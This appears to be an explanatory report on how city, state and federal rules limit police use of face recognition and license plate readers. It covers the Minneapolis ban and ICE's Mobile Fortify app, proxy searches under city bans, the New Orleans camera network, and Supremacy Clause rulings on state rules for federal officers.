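# AI oversight when the agency using the tool answers to a different government

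## Who makes the rules and who uses the tool

Governments limit how public bodies use AI mostly by giving orders to their own staff. Those orders do not bind agencies that answer to a different government, such as a county sheriff's office, a federal agency, or the police of another state or country. In the United States, this problem has come up mainly with police use of face recognition and license plate readers, and Minneapolis is a clear example.

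In February 2021 the Minneapolis City Council unanimously passed council member Steve Fletcher's *Ordinance No. 2021-006* (2021), which bars the city from acquiring or using face recognition technology. On December 9, 2025, Mubashir Hussen, a naturalized US citizen, was going to lunch in the city's Cedar-Riverside neighborhood when an officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a federal agency, got out of an SUV near him. Hussen ran. Officers caught him in a stairwell, handcuffed him and put him in the vehicle. They tried to scan his face, but he did not let them. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026), they then drove him to an ICE office near Fort Snelling and forced him to be scanned. The judge made these findings on a preliminary record, for which the government submitted written statements but called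 no witnesses, though both sides agreed about the first attempt to scan him.

Agents scanned other faces in Minneapolis itself. *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are*, a New York Times article reprinted in Deccan Herald, describes two photographs from January 2026 in which agents in fatigues scan protesters' faces with their phones. A press photograph in Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site, shows agents using a face recognition app on a person detained in the city on January 27.

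None of this broke the city's ordinance, which defines "city" as Minneapolis and its departments, boards, commissions, officers and employees when they act on its behalf. The remedies are also limited to the city. An employee who intentionally breaks the rule faces discipline, the department must delete the data, and no proceeding under the city's jurisdiction may receive the results as evidence. Anyone who wants a court to enforce the ban must give the city 30 days to correct the violation before petitioning for an order against it. Neither the definition nor the remedies cover an ICE officer. The ordinance also has a clause on preemption, the displacement of a state or local law by a conflicting law of a higher government. Under that clause, nothing in the ban creates a power or duty that conflicts with federal or state law.

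### The parties

The Minneapolis council was the rule-maker here, the government or regulator that wants to limit how an AI tool is used. ICE was the deploying agency, the public body whose staff use the tool. The other parties are the person whose face or car the tool records and, usually, a vendor, the company that supplies or runs the tool.

A government can give orders to its own employees, usually regulate companies that do business in its territory, and attach terms to the money it spends. Depending on the constitution, it often has little power over another government's officers. ICE takes its orders from the federal executive and gets its powers and budget from Congress, so a federal statute could restrict the agency in ways the Minneapolis ordinance could not. In September 2026, members of Congress revived a proposal to require explicit congressional authorization for federal biometric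 systems (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026).

A vendor answers to its customer under a contract, and that customer may not be the agency using the tool. ICE's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, is an example. The 2025 *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public list from ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), names the vendor as NEC, a Japanese technology company. But NEC supplies Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency. ICE gets its results through CBP and has no contract with NEC. A government that tried to limit ICE's scans through NEC would therefore be interfering in NEC's contract with CBP.

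The government that makes the rules cares because the person scanned is often its own resident. That person has signed no agreement and may not learn that a search took place. Mahamed Eydarus, another plaintiff in the Minnesota case, was clearing snow from a parking space in Cedar-Riverside when ICE officers surrounded him and his mother. After about 20 minutes, they told him that he was a citizen and free to go. He had not given them his name or any identification, and he does not know how they learned he was a citizen.

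### Kinds of mismatch

A city can run into this problem even when no federal agency is involved. When the Minneapolis council passed its ban, the sheriff of Hennepin County, which contains the city, had face recognition technology and often shared resources with the city's police. The ban did not extend to the sheriff, according to Minnesota Daily's *Minneapolis City Council unanimously votes yes on facial recognition technology ban*. The council could control only the city's side of the relationship. It barred city police from using the sheriff's system, which used technology from the company Cognitec, and from asking the sheriff's office to search for them, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*.

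A proxy search is a search that one agency runs on behalf of another. Police routinely request them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that some large cities have their own face recognition systems and operators, while many more local departments turn to state agencies, the FBI or fusion centers, which are regional offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. If a city bans only the software, its police can still ask one of these bodies for the result.

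States face the same difficulty with federal agencies. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued DHS, alleging that the department had used Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times (Burke and Tau, *Department of Homeland Security intensifies surveillance in immigration raids, sweeping in citizens*, 2026). A state cannot discipline a federal agent or cut a federal budget. It is also constrained by intergovernmental immunity, the US constitutional rule that states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors.

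One state has no authority over another. If a state forbids the use of its license plate records for immigration enforcement, an officer who can search those records from a state with no such rule may still be acting lawfully at home. Across national borders, the rule-maker is often a privacy regulator. It may be able to fine a company that puts local residents' photographs into a search database, but it has no authority over the foreign police force that pays for the searches.

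The last mismatch is the reverse, in which local officers use a federal tool. Under a 287(g) agreement, local officers enforce federal immigration law under federal supervision. In November 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that CBP had launched an app for them, Mobile Identify. The officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. By the following summer, ICE planned to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand agencies, as Cox reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, described a DHS document with plans to issue local police the technology that federal immigration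 agents use.

In these cases a local or state government employs the officer, while a federal agency provides the app. It is unclear whether a ban worded like Minneapolis's would apply to such an officer. Minneapolis's ban covers employees "acting on behalf of the City", and an officer under federal supervision could argue that the work was done for ICE.

### How the two technologies work

A face recognition search needs a photograph, matching software and a database of known faces. Geraghty (2021) describes the steps in *Facial Recognition Report*, a guide for the National League of Cities. The software detects a face in the image, adjusts the image so the face can be compared with others, and converts the face's features into a code, usually called a template. It then compares that template with those in the database. In verification, the software compares the template with one record to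 check that a person is who they claim to be. In identification, it searches the whole database and returns one or more possible matches, or none.

The threshold is a setting that determines how alike two templates must be before the system reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. DHS told the Associated Press that Mobile Fortify's threshold is deliberately high. The choice of database also matters, because a search can only find people who are in it. Police forces generally keep mug shots, and when Geraghty wrote, at least 26 states also let law enforcement search driver's license and ID photos.

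An officer still has to decide what to do with the result of a face scan. Burke and Tau recount that agents in a Minneapolis suburb scanned Luis Martinez's face in January 2026, found no match, and let him go only when he produced his US passport. In Columbia Heights, another suburb, a scan showed that Ramon Menera was a citizen. A supervisor ordered his release, but by Menera's account, which the judge found credible, the agent resisted the order two or three times.

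A license plate reader is a camera system that records passing vehicles' plates in a searchable database, along with the time and place. The cameras, mounted at roadsides or on patrol cars, photograph every passing vehicle, whether or not anyone suspects the driver of anything, and software converts the plate images to text. Police can search for a plate number to see where and when cameras recorded it, or put it on a watch list and get an alert the next time a camera does. One camera's records reveal little, but when many agencies pool their records, an officer can trace a car across city and state lines. ICE also has an AI tool for plate scans. Its purpose, according to a DHS description quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, is to identify "vehicle movements and patterns that might otherwise be missed".

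On January 14, 2026, immigration officers in Minnesota scanned the plate of a gray sedan with their phones and got the owner's name and immigration status from a federal database, Sahan Journal reported. That is more than a registration check. A plate reader network could have added a history of where the car had been.

Different bodies can control different parts of a search, and the power to limit it can also be divided among them. Mobile Fortify sends what the agent captures to systems that CBP manages. These systems hold or draw on millions of biometric records, including passport and visa photos, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Plate readers often work differently, with a company hosting the records of many police departments and letting them search one another's.

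| Part of the search | Mobile Fortify | Plate reader network hosted by a vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photo | An ICE agent takes it with a phone; the app sends it to CBP | A camera belonging to, or leased by, a local agency takes it |
| Database | CBP manages the systems that hold or reach the records | The vendor stores the records; the local agency typically chooses who else may search them |
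| Search | CBP runs the matching models, with NEC as its vendor; the app displays the result | An officer at any agency with access enters a plate; the vendor's software runs the search |
| Log | DHS's inventory entry names no keeper | The vendor's system records the search; the local agency can typically inspect the record |

Everything in the Mobile Fortify column belongs to the federal government or its supplier. CBP uses the same matching systems to check travelers at ports of entry, so changing them could affect airports as well as street stops. In the plate reader column, the local agency makes some decisions itself, for instance through its sharing settings in the network of Flock Safety, a large plate reader vendor.

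### Ways of setting a limit

Rule-makers have a handful of designs to choose from, and these differ mainly in whom they address.

- A direct ban forbids a use of the tool itself, and it applies to users outside the rule-maker's own staff. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*, in Oregon, is a ban of this sort, though it covers only private entities, in places of public accommodation.
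- A rule for one's own agencies binds the rule-maker's departments and employees. Minneapolis's ordinance belongs here, as do the other bans on local police use of face recognition; ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, puts the number of jurisdictions with one at over 20.
- A vendor duty is a legal obligation on the supplier, whoever the customer is. A law might, for example, require a company to delete a resident's face template on request.
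- A purchase condition is a requirement that a government sets for companies that want to sell to it.
- A usage restriction is a contract term by which a vendor limits what its customer may do with the tool.
- A technical control is a limit inside the tool, such as a blocked search or a disabled sharing setting.
- An audit log is the tool's record of who searched, when, and for what stated reason.

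The Minneapolis ordinance on face recognition combines several kinds of limits and goes a little beyond the conduct of city staff. It bars the city from signing a contract that helps another party develop or improve face recognition, or that gives the other party access to information for that purpose. City employees also may not knowingly request or use information from someone else's face recognition search. If they receive some by accident, they must stop using it and delete it as far as the law permits. The city clerk reports to the council every year on violations and how the city responded.

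## City bans on face recognition and searches run by other agencies

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition (Mehrotra, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, 2019). By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use, according to a trade group's count cited in a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, 2024). City police trade photographs and tips with agencies that have no ban, so a ban's effect depends a good deal on how it treats searches run by other agencies.

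### What the ordinances forbid

The main provision of San Francisco's face recognition ban, in the city's Administrative Code, forbids departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. Obtaining would include accepting a gift or a free trial as well as buying, and the ban on retaining means a department cannot keep software it already had. "Access" covers an officer who logs in to a sheriff's system that the city does not own. The ban on information is aimed at proxy searches, which another agency runs on the department's behalf.

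Both halves of San Francisco's sentence apply to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, the ban does not cover a match that a neighboring town's police produce on their own computers. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* has the same four verbs without this qualifier. However, the next subsection of San Francisco's code suggests that departments may not request such matches. It excuses a department that inadvertently receives or uses a result, provided the department did not request it and lists it in an annual report. The first condition would have little purpose if departments were free to ask. San Francisco's police have not relied on the literal reading either, and their spokesman told MacMillan that requests to outside agencies violated the ordinance.

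The qualifier could matter more if the Department of Homeland Security goes ahead with its plan to give local police face recognition, since an app on a federal phone would not be city-issued.

A December 2019 amendment to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) lets departments keep phones and other products with built-in face recognition if the manufacturer installed the feature, the department cannot delete it, and nobody uses it. For the purposes of the ban, the code's definition of a city department excludes federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. Proposition E, a March 2024 ballot measure, let the police use other surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it, but the face recognition ban still stands.

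Berkeley's ban also covers requests. The text before the Berkeley City Council (2019) that October bars the city manager, and anyone acting for the manager, from requesting the technology or its results. It makes an exception for evidence in a specific criminal investigation that may have come from face recognition but "was not intentionally solicited". Police must disclose any such evidence. If other results reach staff by accident, the ordinance generally requires the city to destroy them promptly and record the incident in its annual technology report, as EFF notes. The Tenth Amendment Center (2019), which campaigns for limits on federal power, warned that police could get around the ban on requests through "wink-wink, nudge-nudge" agreements in which nobody asks outright.

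Pittsburgh's 2020 face recognition ordinance exempts databases, programs and technology "regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity". Council member Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest. He told the council that Pittsburgh's police were already using face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, and that the city had "no control over it whatsoever".

### Why a city cannot bind the state

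Burgess was describing a general limit on city power. American cities get their authority from their states, which can usually narrow it or take it back. State police and state-run intelligence centers take orders from the state.

Baltimore had this problem with its own police department, which was under the authority of the state rather than the city council. In 2021 the council approved a temporary ban on face recognition by residents, businesses and most city agencies, but the ban did not cover the police. According to Route Fifty's *What One City Hopes to Learn by Pausing Use of Facial Recognition*, a shop could not use the technology to track its customers, while the police could keep using the tools they already had. Council member Kristerfer Burnett told Route Fifty that the bill did stop the police from acquiring new face recognition tools. The ban was to run through December 2022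 while a task force considered permanent rules.

Fusion centers are even harder for a city to regulate because they answer to several governments. Mike Sena directs the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves the San Francisco area. He said the city's ban did not apply to the center and that the center ran a face recognition search whenever it got an identification request.

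A state legislature could bind both city and state police, as Vermont's has. It could not command the federal members of a fusion center.

### What police did after the bans

In January 2021, reporters at the news site The Markup read the documents behind 17 bans and spoke with local officials to find out how many bans left these routes open. *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reported that officials in six cities had said, publicly or to The Markup, that police could still get information from outside face recognition searches. The cities were Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda in California, Madison in Wisconsin, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts.

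This method shows what officials thought the law allowed, and they disagreed. Easthampton's police said they could use a match from another law enforcement agency but not from a business. Madison's police said officers could use face recognition provided by businesses. Northampton's police chief thought both sources were allowed, but Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that the city's ban had no exceptions and did not even let police spend staff time on face recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later compared the texts of 17 bans and found that 12 had no exemption for results that another body obtained. Police in a city like Northampton may therefore read a strict ordinance loosely.

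MacMillan looked for actual searches in Austin police emails, which the Post got through public records requests and confidential sources. Austin's council had banned face recognition in June 2020. Its resolution also bars the use of "information obtained" from the technology, so its wording covers searches another agency runs for Austin police. Police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, had an account with Clearview AI, a company that searches billions of photos taken from websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers explicitly asked Leander at least six times to run a photo. In at least seven more cases, Leander sent results, though the documents show no clear request. One Leander officer ran most of these searches, and Austin officers passed his name around as someone who could help.

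Clearview prohibited customers from sharing their access outside their own agency. Its software made results easy to export, and in 2023 the company told customers it would restrict that feature. The Leander officer appears to have pasted images into emails several times after that announcement, which a limit on exporting could not prevent.

In San Francisco, the evidence came from the police department, which city law requires to report every year on how it used surveillance technology. One report listed five requests to outside agencies. Two officers had asked a fusion center for help in robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021, and one of them had also asked the police in neighboring Daly City. None of the five searches returned a match.

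Thirteen searches and five requests are few for two large cities, but both counts are minimums. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said officers commonly used a less visible method, sending other agencies fliers with a suspect's picture, which an agency might then run through its own software without being asked. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory", but at least one case followed that pattern. In 2020, after San Francisco police circulated a bulletin about a suspect in a gun case, Sena's center replied with a face recognition match. The police said several officers had already recognized the man.

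### The argument over outside help

Police see a proxy search as ordinary cooperation on a serious crime. Sena told MacMillan that the center did not want to make anyone violate a policy, but that if it identified a potential murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". In Austin, an officer who received photos from Leander wrote back "That's him!", and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault for allegedly rushing at someone with a knife. Massachusetts governor Charlie Baker cited the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as a reason to keep face recognition available to police.

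Critics reply that the searches also produce false leads. By May 2024, at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, had been wrongfully arrested in cases where face recognition played a role, according to lawsuits they filed. A proxy search may increase that risk because the investigator who gets the result may know little about the tool. Clearview's chief executive warned customers that sharing results with untrained people "may lead to higher chances of mistakes".

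Austin's resolution also allows exceptions for "imminent threat or danger" if the city manager approves, but a police spokeswoman said that neither department nor city officials had authorized the searches that the Post found. The objection that a ban leaves police helpless in an emergency is weak in Austin's case because of this exception. The objection is stronger for ordinary investigations of serious crime, which the exception does not cover. The San Francisco gun case suggests that police would have solved at least some of those cases anyway, but the number is unknown.

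### Comparing the wordings

| City | Asking another agency to search | Using a result that nobody requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | Police treat it as forbidden, though the text refers to "City-issued" tools | Inadvertent use is no violation if the department reports it |
| Berkeley | Forbidden | Allowed as evidence about a specific crime |
| Boston | Forbidden | Police may still get results through other agencies |
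| Minneapolis | Forbidden, along with using a partner's system | Staff must stop using it and delete it, as far as the law permits |
| Pittsburgh | The ban exempts other governments' systems | The same exemption applies |
| Austin | The ban covers "information obtained", with an exception for emergencies | The same rule applies |

A ban on asking other agencies for face searches covers what Austin's detectives did when they emailed Leander. It doesn't cover a flier sent to every department in the region, because the sender can truthfully say that nobody asked for a face search. To cover fliers, an ordinance has to forbid using the result, as Minneapolis's does.

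Minneapolis police had used the Hennepin County sheriff's face recognition system 237 times in five years, according to county records cited by Biometric Update. Police Chief Medaria Arradondo objected that the city council had never consulted him about the ban. The ACLU of Minnesota answered that the subject had come up in its quarterly meetings with him and the city attorney's office.

Police may find a strict rule on results hard to follow. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, who supports the bans, told The Markup that police often struggle to learn where a tip came from and whether face recognition produced it. Crockford worried that police would ignore an ordinance that went so far. San Francisco's approach, under which departments report accidental results, requires less of officers and creates a written record, but it works only if officers know, and admit, how the tip arose.

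Outsiders have few ways to learn that police used face recognition. MacMillan found that investigators rarely mention it in their reports, and prosecutors in most places need not tell a defendant about it because they treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence. After Miami police used face recognition to arrest protesters, the arrest reports noted only "investigative means", and defense lawyers learned about it from NBC. The agency that runs a proxy search also probably holds the record of it, and the city cannot order that agency to hand it over. San Francisco has since been able to audit license plate searches done for outside agencies, but its own police ran those searches.

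Even a known breach may have no consequences. San Francisco's ordinance lets a person affected by a violation sue the city for a court order and recover legal fees if they win. But the city first gets written notice and 30 days to correct the problem, and the person can't sue if it does. This procedure suits a continuing practice better than a proxy search, which is over in minutes and which the department may be able to "correct" with a reminder to staff. Oakland's ordinance is stronger here because it allows any person to sue and provides damages for people whose faces the city searched.

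The San Francisco police department's internal investigators examined all five requests, but the city imposed no consequences on the department, which would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. Austin's police promised a review in 2024. The city council had not known of the complaint, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

### New Orleans and the private camera network

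In New Orleans, a private nonprofit ran the searches, and police received the results automatically. The city council first banned police use of face recognition in 2020. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, the vote came a month after the news site revealed that police were using the technology despite years of denials.

The ban lasted less than two years. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request face recognition searches in violent crime cases, according to Police Magazine (2022). A coalition that included EPIC, a privacy group, had urged the council to keep the ban, arguing that such tools had "no demonstrated impact on crime," according to EPIC's summary of the coalition's letter (2022). The council added rules that August. An earlier draft would have required a judge's approval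 for each request, but the council dropped that requirement after criminal court judges objected, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

Under the 2022 rules, police must send a still image to a state-run fusion center in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners must agree on a match. Police must also report the searches to the council and may not use face recognition for general surveillance. The Marshall Project (2025) pointed out that the rules were written on the assumption that the police do the searching.

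Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It now draws on about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. About 200 of them can run live face recognition, which compares people's faces with a watch list as they walk past. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to police officers' phones. Lagarde said the officers could not search the system or edit the watch list themselves.

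The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) traced the alerts through police reports, court records and Project NOLA's social media posts. The network had played a role in dozens of arrests since early 2023. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, although the ordinance limits searches to violent crime. San Francisco's annual report had exposed its police department's breaches, but a similar requirement in New Orleans did not because the police left all of these cases out of their mandatory reports to the council.

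Some city officials argued that there had been no breach. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a call from Lagarde to a call from a neighbor who sees a crime from a window. That comparison fits an unprompted tip, but the Post found that police had often asked Lagarde for help. In one case a detective sent him still images of a man who had snatched a cellphone. Lagarde found better footage by searching for the man's clothing, then used face recognition to suggest a name. Once police had a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him and alerted officers. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the face recognition. A police sergeant said that the detective had asked only for video of the suspect, not for his location.

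The official route, through the fusion center, had given police little by comparison. Investigators complained that the center was slow and often found nothing, and department records showed that it had helped in only one case that led to an arrest since October 2022. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests, but nobody can check that figure because the city does not track these cases and the nonprofit publishes only some of them. Still, the gap helps explain why officers preferred the app and why police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick asked the council in 2025 for access to live alerts, a request reported in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Kirkpatrick also said that face recognition had identified one of ten inmates who escaped from the city jail that May.

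Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts to her officers in April 2025, after a captain flagged them in a review. The Post had begun requesting records about the alerts in February. The pause stopped the app notifications, but Project NOLA's staff still got the alerts and passed on suspects' locations to city police by phone, text and email. In December, Lagarde described these messages to NPR as "unsolicited" tips (*Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, 2025). That description can matter under a city ban, as Berkeley's exception for unsolicited evidence shows. But Lagarde knows whom the police are looking for, so they have little need to request tips.

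Kirkpatrick's order also had no effect on other governments' officers. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reported that in August 2025, according to Lagarde, the automated alerts still went to the US Marshals Service, two other federal agencies and a Louisiana State Police unit that patrols New Orleans. State troopers in the French Quarter could therefore act on alerts that city officers were no longer supposed to receive.

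The council considered an ordinance that would have legalized the arrangement, allowing live face recognition for 49 listed crimes, from murder to purse snatching, and barring the use of its data for immigration enforcement. Louisiana's Act 399, in force since August 2025, makes it a felony for local officials to intentionally reject a formal request for cooperation from ICE. At that time, a federal court agreement limited the city police's role in immigration enforcement and took precedence over the state law, but the city and the state were both asking a court to end it. Council member JP Morrell said he would vote against the proposal because its ban on immigration use could not withstand the state law.

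One of the sponsors had withdrawn the ordinance by late September, and his campaign said the ordinance needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). A plan for the city to build its own system also stalled. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that officials feared losing control of the system to other agencies.

The city may have more power over Project NOLA than over the state police, because the cameras are on private property inside its borders. Portland, Oregon, used this kind of power to ban private face recognition, except where other laws require it. A similar rule in New Orleans might apply to some of the bars and hotels that host the cameras, and so stop alerts to state and federal officers as well as to the city's own. Louisiana could still override such a rule.

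The 2022 ordinance remains the city's rule, and compliance with it is in dispute. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) wrote for the ACLU in April that the program was still operating despite the announced pause, and in more problematic ways than the Post had first reported.

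## What a state may require of federal officers and their contractors

City bans on face recognition apply to the city's own staff, so federal officers can ignore them. In 2025 and 2026 several states and cities passed laws that expressly cover federal officers. Those laws dealt mostly with masks and badges, and the court cases described here are not about AI. But the judges decided them under general constitutional rules that also limit any state law on face recognition, license plate readers or other AI tools.

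The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law prevail over state law, limits what a state may require of federal officers and their contractors. Courts apply it in two main ways. Under preemption, a federal statute, or an agency decision made under one, overrides a conflicting state law. Intergovernmental immunity protects the federal government's operations even on subjects that Congress has never addressed.

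### From McCulloch to the two-part test

In 1818 Maryland imposed a tax that fell on the Baltimore branch of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had created. The branch's cashier, James McCulloch, refused to pay, and the Supreme Court ruled for the bank in McCulloch v. Maryland (1819). Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a state that could tax a federal institution could destroy it, and that one state's voters would control a government belonging to the whole nation. He concluded that states had no power to tax the bank's operations or "in any manner" control them.

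Read literally, that would excuse a mail carrier from obeying a stop sign. The Court was more careful a century later in Johnson v. Maryland (1920). It threw out the state's conviction of a Post Office employee for driving a mail truck without a state license, because the license rule would have made him stop work until a state official found him competent, and judging his competence was the Post Office's job. But the Court suggested that states could still apply general rules that affect federal work only incidentally, such as a rule on how to turn at street corners.

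Congress can also consent to state regulation. In Mayo v. United States (1943), the Court held that Florida could not charge inspection fees on fertilizer that the federal government was distributing, and in Hancock v. Train (1976), it held that Kentucky could not make federal facilities get state air pollution permits. Both opinions left Congress free to subject federal activities to state rules if it did so clearly. Congress did this after Hancock by amending the Clean Air Act, and it could do the same for federal use of face recognition.

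Federal contractors once had much of the government's protection from state law, because the Supreme Court struck down state laws that merely made federal work more expensive. The Court began to abandon that approach in the late 1930s. The modern test, which it restated in United States v. Washington (2022), prohibits state laws that regulate the United States directly or that discriminate against the federal government or those it deals with, such as contractors.

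The Washington case was about Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site that federal contractors are cleaning up. A 2018 state law made it easier for these contractors' workers to get compensation by presuming that their work had caused their illnesses. It didn't cover state or private employees who did similar work. The Court unanimously struck the law down. Washington could have raised compensation costs for employers generally, but it had raised them only for the federal government's contractors. Congress had allowed states to apply their compensation laws at federal sites, but the Court found that the statute did not clearly permit states to discriminate against federal contractors.

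In practice, a court that gets a challenge to a state rule can work through it in this order:

1. Whom does the rule bind? If it binds a federal agency or its officers in their official work, it is invalid unless Congress has clearly consented. General rules like the one on turning at corners may be an exception.
2. If the rule binds a private company, does it treat federal contractors worse than comparable firms, or the federal government worse than other customers? If so, it is invalid as discrimination.
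3. If it does neither, does it conflict with a federal statute, regulation or contracting decision? A neutral rule can still fail here.

### Badges, masks and the speed-limit analogy

California passed two laws on September 20, 2025, in response to federal immigration raids. The No Secret Police Act restricted masks. The No Vigilantes Act required officers out of uniform to display their agency and a name or badge number during planned arrests and crowd control, with exceptions for undercover work, tactical teams and emergencies, among others. A willful violation was a misdemeanor, but an agency could protect its officers from prosecution by publishing an identification policy that met the state's requirements.

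The federal government sued that November. On February 9, 2026, Judge Christina Snyder of the federal district court in Los Angeles blocked the mask ban and let the identification rule stand. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Court Blocks California Ban on Masked Federal Law Enforcement* (2026), a legal blog post, reprints much of her reasoning. Snyder found that the mask ban probably discriminated against federal officers because it covered them and local officers but exempted state ones, such as the California Highway Patrol. The identification rule, however, applied to officers of every government.

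The remaining argument was that the rule regulated the United States directly. California had compared its laws to traffic laws such as speed limits, as WRGA News reported, and said that they affected federal work only incidentally. Snyder agreed. A speed limit also dictates how a federal officer does part of the job, and states can generally enforce it. The government had not shown that hiding officers' identities was essential to their work. No federal law or regulation required it, and agencies left the choice to individual officers, some of whom worked unmasked alongside masked colleagues. An officer who needed to break the rule in a particular case could claim Supremacy Clause immunity, which protects a federal officer from state prosecution for an act that federal law authorized and that was necessary and proper to the officer's duties.

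The blog post's author doubted the ruling because Johnson had allowed for general rules where the United States had not spoken, and the federal government had endorsed masks, though it did not require them.

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of California*, the court suspended the identification rule on February 19 while it considered the request for a longer injunction. A three-judge panel granted the request on April 22. Judge Bennett wrote for the panel in *United States of America v. State of California* (2026) that the federal government was likely to win because the rule tried to control how federal officers enforced federal law.

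Bennett said that the lower court had "asked the wrong question". Courts consider how much a state law interferes with federal work when the state regulates contractors or other private employers, but any interference is too much when the state regulates the federal government itself. It therefore made no difference that wearing a badge was a light burden or that California's own officers had to wear one too. The panel also declined to weigh California's public safety reasons against the injunction.

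The speed-limit analogy failed because anyone can drive too fast, while the identification rule applied only to law enforcement. Bennett read the general rules contemplated in Johnson as those regulating "conduct that any ordinary citizen could perform", but California was regulating something that only governments do. Snyder had answered this point by noting that many general laws cover a single group, such as drivers or physicians. The appeals court's distinction is easier to apply than Snyder's because a judge doesn't have to decide which police practices are essential. But it also means that a state cannot make a rule for federal police valid by keeping it mild, neutral and full of exceptions.

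These were rulings on preliminary relief, which a court grants before it finally decides a case. On November 19, 2026, the Justice Department announced that a district judge had made an injunction against the California laws permanent, according to *California's Unconstitutional Laws Endangering ICE Agents Struck Down by Permanent Injunction* (Bannister, 2026), an article on a conservative media site.

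Philadelphia's version was stricter. The city barred officers from wearing masks or concealing identifying information, required visible badges and marked vehicles, and set civil and criminal penalties. In its June 18 complaint, the Justice Department (2026) relied on the Ninth Circuit's opinion. Scarcella (2026) reported in *US judge halts Philadelphia’s ‘ICE Out’ ban* that Judge Chad Kenney blocked the key provisions for federal officers on July 2, five days before they were to take effect, and called the city's approach "blatantly impermissible." Kenney worried that if Philadelphia could do this, every other municipality could write its own rules about when federal officers may conceal their identities. The city had answered safety objections by pointing to its exceptions for undercover and surveillance work, but, as in California, the exceptions did not help.

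Judges elsewhere have ruled the same way. In August a federal judge found New York's ban on face coverings probably violated the Supremacy Clause, according to Police1's *N.Y. can’t ban federal agents from wearing face coverings, judge rules* (2026). On November 23 the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and four other states, kept Virginia's mask and identification law blocked for federal officers. Judge Toby Heytens wrote that "states may not issue orders directly to the federal government", quoted in All Virginia News' *Federal appeals court lets Virginia limit local ICE cooperation* (2026). Judge Robert King dissented on this point, arguing that the injunction restricted Virginia's traditional police powers.

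The Justice Department (2026) sued Denver over its mask and identification ordinance on October 8, and the mayor promised to defend the ordinance "to the very end", according to Contreras (2026), in *Trump's DOJ sues Denver over ICE mask ban*. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit and Minnesota is in the Eighth, so neither appeals court's decision binds judges there. But a city that wants a different result now has to persuade a court to disagree with both.

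In announcing the Denver suit, a senior Justice Department lawyer said that what officers wear on duty is for the federal government to decide. The government could make the same argument about a phone with a face recognition app.

States can still prosecute under their ordinary criminal law, although the immunity defense limits this. A federal agent who used a face search to track down a former partner, for example, would have trouble showing that the search was necessary to an official duty. A state can also sue over conduct it can't regulate, as Illinois did over Homeland Security's face scanning.

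### Rules for federal contractors

A state can regulate the companies that supply or run a federal tool more freely than it can regulate federal officers. "Private contractors do not stand on the same footing as the federal government," the Ninth Circuit wrote in GEO Group v. Newsom (2022). *Within Bounds*, a 2026 article by Washburn University law professor Rubenstein, sets out the ordinary rule. A contractor rarely becomes part of the government by signing a federal contract, so states can usually apply their laws on wages, safety, licensing and consumer protection to it on the same terms as to other private firms. A state law isn't invalid merely because it makes the contract more expensive, even if the government ends up paying the difference.

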